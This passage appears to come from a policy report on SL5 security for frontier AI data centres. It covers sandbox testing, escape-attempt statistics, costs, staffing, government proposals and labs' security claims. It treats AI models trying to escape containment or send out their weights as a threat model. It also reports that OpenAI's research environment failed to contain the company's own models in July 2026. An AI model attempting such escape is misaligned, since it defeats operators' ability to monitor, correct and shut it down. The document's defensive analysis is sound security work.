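A failed attack shows only that particular attackers found no way out in the time they had. In early 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles that AISI later gave to Mythos Preview, so a sandbox that resisted every model at that time had passed a fairly easy test. When a developer first runs a new model stronger than any other, no equally strong model is available to test the sandbox. Operators can compensate by giving testers advantages, such as the source code and control of one partition, which the HACMS attackers had, but nobody knows how large a gap in skill this makes up for.

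The number of attempts also matters. If 300 independent escape attempts all fail, the assessor can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1 percent of such attempts would succeed. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and each of the building's 1,250 copies made one attempt a day, the chance of at least one escape on the first day would be 1 − 0.9999^1,250, or about 12 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a flaw that one copy finds may work for all the others.

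As Dalrymple argued, a proof about an isolation layer does not weaken as attackers improve. Neither does a physical limit on how much data a link can carry. A stronger model might compress the weights further or choose more damaging bits to send, but it cannot make the link carry more bits.

Proofs and physical limits both still rest on assumptions, such as that the processor follows its specification or that the building has no second link, and a stronger model would look for the false ones. Assessors can often only test these assumptions, not prove them, but this gives them a short list to check rather than everything a hostile program might do. They should record the date of each test and how skilled the testers were, and treat the result as expired when a stronger model arrives. They should also recheck a proof when the code or hardware changes, and a physical limit when the building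 or its equipment changes.

### The slowest parts of SL5

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and wants laboratories to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough to change procedures and install software, but several other parts must already exist.

| Item | Why it has to start early |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | Security features must be in the design before production; one estimate puts a change to leading designs at 1 to 4 years |
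| Buildings | Shielding, soundproofing and power filters are hard to add around working servers |
| Staff | Vetting and training take time, and adequate vetting may need government help |
| Suppliers | Moving production to trusted countries takes years |
| Data screening | Nobody has a detector that is reliable against capable attackers |

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Companies are putting up AI data centres at an unprecedented rate, so many of the buildings in use in 2029 may already be too far along for that. Most AI chips are produced and packaged in Taiwan, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving supply chains to the United States will take years that the country may not have.

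Staffing is also slow to build up. The draft lets only people with the highest clearance enter protected areas without an escort, and requires two of them to be present at all times. Covering one area around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. The draft also does not settle how to screen foreign staff to the same standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it requires.

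### What SL5 would cost in money and research speed

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. He also cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research might take five years. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

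Slower research may be a bigger drawback. If a new training method needs 20 versions before it works in a weight enclave, and testing and signing each one takes a day, the approvals alone add 20 days. Containment disrupts training across several sites more. Conventional training combines results from all the accelerators at every step, often tens of thousands of times in a run. With one delivery of drives a day, two sites could combine their results only 90 times in a 90-day run.

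Comer and Young accepted heavy restrictions in their plan. Their data centre would operate intermittently, run fixed software, have no networking, take in few physical supplies and keep few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose centre "has limited upside". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a similarly restricted design, with one-way links between strictly separated partitions and formal proofs for the most important components. RAND argues that such SL5 facilities can be built today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

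That is encouraging for running finished models, but a laboratory whose models do AI research has to change its software constantly. RAND's design therefore does not show that a developer can have SL5 security and fast research in one building. RAND also recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its conclusion rests on engineering analysis rather than experience with a working facility.

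### Proposals for government help

Nevo doubts that companies will pay for SL5 on their own. Much of the harm from a breach would fall on other people, and a company that spends heavily on security could lose ground to rivals that do not. He proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led from the White House, that would give the United States the option of SL5 without obliging anyone to use it immediately.

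The sprint would include a feasibility study and small pilot centres that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model whose need for strong protection was discovered only after training. If they succeeded, the government would build and own full-scale facilities, and run them in partnership with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Other agencies would fund verification tools, share anti-tamper technology and trace the hardware supply chain from factory to data centre.

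ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and spend more on security research. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a similar designation for AI data centres, with federal baselines for cyber and physical security. If the baselines bound every developer, those that spend on security would be at less of a disadvantage. A regulator would also have to enforce the baselines, and RAND has studied how this is done in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. Neither designation would shorten the wait for suitable accelerators.

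### What laboratories say about their own security

As of late 2026, no leading laboratory seems to have stated publicly which RAND level it meets. OpenAI's August report lists new safeguards but names no level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protecting weights as a common element of 12 companies' policies, though these policies are statements of intent and don't show what the companies have achieved.

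Some of those intentions were modest. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. DeepMind has since updated its policy, so Nevo's description may be out of date.

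Outsiders' estimates are also rough. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. RAND's 2026 study of research know-how suggests that most frontier developers might already follow practices close to the study's lower levels. The events of July 2026 are more direct evidence. OpenAI's research environment failed to contain the company's own models, which shows that the environment was far from what SL5 containment would need, though it doesn't show how well the company protects its weights.

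### The dispute over whether SL5 is worth attempting

Some people who have worked on high-security systems think SL5 is unattainable. They argue that nobody can keep a regularly used file safe for two years from one of a major state's top spying operations, and that RAND's measures don't cover some standard espionage techniques. They also expect companies to reject the rules on isolation and suppliers, adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. Some of them would put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft.

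Past thefts support part of this view. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on it. Chinese state hackers also stole 22 million records related to US security clearances. The US government had strong reasons to protect both, and a great deal of money to spend on it.

Ladish accepts that leading states can break into almost any target, but he notes that doing so is expensive. Finding a new software flaw can cost millions of dollars, and using it may reveal it to defenders, so even strong states have to choose their targets. Partial measures can therefore help considerably. In the earlier example, ten operations with a 5 percent chance each gave a state a 40 percent chance of at least one success. If better security cut each chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 10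 percent. RAND's plan for SL3 is a practical partial measure, with controls against 31 highly feasible attack routes.

This argument is weakest for the most valuable models, because a state that wants one badly enough will spend what the attack requires. It also works less well for containing a model than for preventing theft. A state that finds one laboratory too expensive to attack can try another, but a contained model has only one building to escape from. Delay is more useful against a model than against a state, because each failed attempt gives the operators a chance to notice and switch the model off, an option they don't have against a foreign intelligence agency.

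The prediction that companies will never adopt such measures looks right so far for full isolation but wrong for smaller steps. No leading developer seems to have announced that it has moved its frontier research onto an air-gapped network, but Anthropic has limited outgoing data, and OpenAI is narrowing or removing outbound connections across its research clusters. Security staff from both companies also contributed to the SL5 draft, although Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not imply endorsement.

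The concern about weak substitutes is a good reason to write down the claims before construction begins. If a company later replaced an air gap with a filter, it would have to change its claim from "no connection" to "a connection that carries only approved traffic", and an outside assessor could then ask for evidence that the filter works.
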